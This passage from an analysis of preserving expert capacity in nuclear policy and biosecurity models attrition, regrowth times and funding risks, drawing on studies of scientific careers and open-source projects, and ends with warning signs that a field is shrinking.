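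All these figures assume that people leave for separate reasons. If one funder pays everybody and has a 5% chance each year of ending the programme, the core has a 40% chance of disappearing within ten years, whether it has 20 members or 200. Suppose instead that two funders, each with the same 5% risk, pay half the experts in every specialty. If the core can replace either funder within a year, it disappears only if both leave in the same year. The chance of that is 0.25% a year, or about 2.5% over ten years, if the funders decide independently. Funders who read the same AI forecasts may well leave together.

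There is good evidence that a second source of money helps. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied American biomedical laboratories renewing their main type of federal research grant. They compared laboratories where the money stopped for more than 30 days before the grant was renewed with similar ones where it arrived on time. In laboratories with only one such grant, the gap made staff 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to stop working in the United States. It had no effect on employment in laboratories with several.

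Most people in a laboratory stay through a short funding gap. But graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were 6.1 percentage points more likely to drop out of US employment, while Tham and colleagues found no such effect on faculty. A funding gap therefore mainly removes the trainees on whom a small core depends. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the harm happens early.

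### Growing back to full size

The size of the core affects how quickly the field can grow, because experts have to train the newcomers. If the field grows by a steady proportion g each year, the time it needs is:

years to regrow = ln(300 ÷ size of core) ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Size of core | Years at 15% growth | Years at 25% growth | Years at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.4 | 12.1 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
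| 100 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 130 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

A core of 130 people growing 25% a year reaches 300 in under four years, while a core of 20 takes about twelve. A core of 60 is fairly safe if it replaces people as they leave, but it would still need seven years to rebuild the field. A funder who wants the field back within five years needs a core of about 100 people, however good it is at training successors.

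Growth of 25% a year may also be optimistic. If a tenth of the experts still leave every year, the field has to produce new experts equal to 35% of its size each year. With three years of training, every three experts would have to supervise about four trainees while also working on the problem that had made the field necessary again. Former specialists would help because they need less training. If 40 of them came back at the start, a core of 60 would need about five years instead of seven.

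At $200,000 a person, the figure used earlier for nuclear winter researchers, a core of 60 costs $12m a year and one of 130 costs $26m. The $5m core in the two-stage example would have only 25 people, who would need 11 years to rebuild a field of 300. In the three years the example allows, they could rebuild a field of about 50. A funder trying to preserve a field of 300 on $5m a year would have to choose about four specialties to protect, or rely heavily on former specialists coming back.

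### Testing the assumptions

A loss of 10% a year is about right for scientists at the start of their careers. In *Quantifying attrition in science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed 142,776 scientists who began publishing in 2000 and 232,843 who began in 2010, across 38 mostly rich countries. About 42% of the 2010 group were still publishing after nine years, a loss of about 9% a year. Losses slow with experience, and the 2000 group lost only about 5% a year between their tenth and fifteenth years. At that rate, a core of established experts would need to start with 60 people instead of 130 if nobody who left were replaced.

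Scientists who stop publishing may still be working in government or industry, where a funder could find them. Kwiek and Szymula also cover only science, engineering, mathematics and medicine. There seem to be no comparable published figures for nuclear policy analysts or biosecurity researchers, who may depend more on short grants. There also seem to be no measurements of how long either group takes to train. UNMOVIC trained working specialists as inspectors in a month, but someone new to the science might need a doctorate first. A foundation could get better numbers cheaply by asking its grantees when each analyst joined, became able to work unsupervised, and left.

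The model includes people but not buildings or equipment, and evidence from German universities broadly supports this omission. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with those of Allied bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientific talent reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. A pandemic laboratory might suffer more from losing its building, because modern biology needs more equipment than most research did in the 1930s, but a nuclear policy institute needs little more than offices.

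The model also treats all experts as equal. Waldinger found that losing leading scientists did far more damage than losing others, because the leading scientists attracted other good ones. A core of 60 competent people could survive for ten years and then fail to grow if nobody wants to join them.

Research on the deaths of leading scientists gives a more complicated picture. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 scientists who died suddenly and found a lasting fall of 5–8% in their collaborators' quality-adjusted output. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared those subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

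After a star scientist died, collaborators published 20.7% less in the affected subfields, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, these newcomers had made up for the whole decline. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be among the most highly cited. The star had apparently discouraged outsiders from entering while alive.

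The results from Azoulay and colleagues give funders a reason not to build a core around one dominant person. They are weaker evidence that a small field can survive losing its leaders. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so plenty of people could move into a subfield that had lost its leader, and grants were still available when they did. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Very few people in nearby fields could take over from an analyst of Russian early-warning radar, and after a funder has left there may be no grant to attract them.

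They also found signs that fewer outsiders entered where the star's former collaborators were close-knit or controlled access to grants and journals. A core would probably be close-knit, since it is small by design, and control access to grants, since its members would advise the funder on whom to hire. The funder could reduce this risk by giving someone outside the core a say in who joins.

Open-source software shows what happens when a project loses all its experts at once but keeps its records. Anyone can read and reuse the code, but most projects depend on a few people who understand it. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They defined a project's main developers as the smallest group who together were the main authors of at least half its files. In 57% of projects, this was one person.

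All the main developers had left 315 of the projects, and 128 of these (41%) attracted a new one. One new main developer was enough in 86% of the recoveries. In 64% of them, the new developer arrived within a year, and hardly any arrived after the third year. The researchers surveyed 33 of the people who had taken over. The most common reason they gave was that they used the software themselves, and their most common complaints were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main copy.

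Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis with 36,464 projects, most of them less popular. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. The gap between 16% and 90% is probably due partly to definitions as well as popularity. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still contributing at least a year later, which leaves out projects that everyone abandoned together. The projects that recovered were younger than the others in the first study but older in the second.

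Even the more favourable figure means that most abandoned projects did not recover, although all their contents were freely available. Some may have been finished, which would make the failure rate look worse than it was. But software also has users who can repair it to meet their own needs, whereas the users of nuclear policy research are mostly officials, who are unlikely to resign to revive a closed institute. A funder who leaves an archive for someone to pick up therefore probably faces worse odds of a revival than these software projects did.

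Kenna and Berche (2010) built a mathematical model of how researchers interact in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*. In the model, a group's quality depends more on these interactions than on the average ability of its members. They used the results of a British assessment of university research to estimate critical sizes for many disciplines. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) explains that groups below a lower critical size are vulnerable, and that adding people improves quality less once a group is above an upper critical size. The model doesn't settle whether the core should be in one place.

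The idea that research groups need a minimum size is disputed, and *Academic research groups* (2015) acknowledges that several citation analyses found no sign of one. Still, 60 people each at a different institution would have trouble training anybody. Putting them all in one institute would make them all depend on one director and one budget. Three or four groups, each covering several specialties and overlapping somewhat, seem a reasonable compromise.

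### The separate cost of data and relationships

Paying experts does not by itself keep their data current or maintain their contacts. The costs below are invented and assume $200,000 for a year of one person's work. The figure for the talks matches Carnegie's grant for unofficial discussions between American and Russian experts, though such a grant may cover more than a year.

| Item | Can a funder store it? | What keeps it usable | Yearly cost |
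|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of reports, papers and recorded interviews | Yes | Hosting, a catalogue and checks that the files still open | $50,000 |
| Five maintained datasets | Only the past records | Half a post each, to add observations and correct errors | $500,000 |
| Security clearances for ten people | No | A day a week each of work that requires a clearance | $400,000 |
| Two series of talks with foreign experts | No | Regular meetings, with junior members present | $700,000 |

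The total is $1.65m a year, the cost of about eight people. If members of the core did this work themselves, the funder would need less extra money, but the members would have less time for research and training. The archive makes up 3% of the total and is the only item a funder can put into storage.

Some gaps in a dataset can be filled later. Commercial satellite companies keep old images, so an analyst could go back and trace several missed years of construction at a missile base. But nobody can interview an official who has died, or collect virus samples from an outbreak that has ended. A funder short of money should therefore keep paying for observations that nobody can make later, and let the analysis wait.

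A foundation cannot maintain a researcher's security clearance by itself, because the holder needs a job that requires one. After a long enough break from such work, the holder faces a new investigation. The practical solution is part-time work for a government department or national laboratory, which might also pay for the researcher's time. The core group would then depend on that employer, so some of the group's members should have no government work and be free to criticise official estimates.

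Relationships are more fragile than skills because a contact ends when either person leaves. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving every year, a contact has a 12% chance of lasting ten years, while a single expert has a 35% chance of staying that long. For a 95% chance that at least one contact survives the decade, the core would need 24 separate pairs. Preserving a skill with the same probability would take seven experts. Officials often change jobs at a higher rate than 10% a year, so contacts with them are even less likely to last.

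Introductions work much better than extra contacts. If a junior analyst attends every meeting a senior analyst has with foreign counterparts, the counterparts already know the successor when the senior analyst retires. This costs an extra air fare and hotel room each time, an expense that is easy to cut because the meeting goes just as well without the junior analyst.

### Warning signs

The simplest way to tell whether a core has become too small is to count the experts in the specialty that has the fewest. A single expert has a 27% chance of leaving within the three years it takes to train a successor. The chance of losing both of two experts in that time is about 7%, and the chance of losing all of three is 2%. The funder should therefore start hiring when any specialty falls to three experts, even if the core as a whole looks healthy.

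Recruitment gives an earlier warning. A core of 60 that loses a tenth of its experts each year has to take on about five newcomers a year to stay the same size, so two years without hiring should worry its funder. An average age that rises by nearly a year every year is also a sign that almost nobody is joining.

Nuclear policy already shows some of these signs. In Scoville Peace Fellowship's *The case for more fun in the nuke field* (2026), a young analyst writes that nonproliferation and disarmament organisations are generally not hiring much, so fewer young people work in the field. A Pacific Forum article published after a July 2025 workshop reported that universities, think tanks and government offices dedicated to nuclear policy had diminished, along with openings for new specialists. In Ploughshares' *Evolving the Field* (2022), a survey of the nuclear policy community, two thirds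 of respondents named shrinking funding as the most critical problem.

People who work in a field have an interest in saying that it needs money, and none of these sources gives the number of experts left in each specialty. But the sources agree with each other and with reports that newcomers left after MacArthur's exit. The problem may predate that exit. The National Interest's *Tested by Crisis* describes a survey during the COVID-19 pandemic whose researchers concluded that some students were already "being pushed out of the field".

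A funder can ask trainees about their plans before they act on them. In March 2025, three economists asked 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in American biomedical laboratories how likely they were to stay in academia, and how likely they had thought this was six months earlier. According to AAU, an association of research universities, the economists regarded the change in the researchers' intentions as an early warning. People may misremember what they thought, so a core should ask the same question every year and compare the answers. If it has only a dozen trainees, talking to each of them would be more informative than calculating a percentage.

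Data and contacts need separate checks. The funder could ask a newcomer to reproduce last year's main estimate from the files without help. If the newcomer can't, the dataset depends on one person's memory. For contacts, the core could record which officials called during the year and whether more than one member knows each of them. Fewer calls may only mean there was no crisis, but if every call goes to the same person, the core will lose those contacts when that person leaves.

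The funder should also decide in advance what to do when a specialty has only one expert left. It can pay for an apprentice and a second expert at once, for about $400,000 more a year, or it can record what the last expert knows and let the specialty end. Paying only the last expert's salary and waiting is the worst choice, because it costs $200,000 a year and still leaves a 27% chance of losing the specialty within three years.
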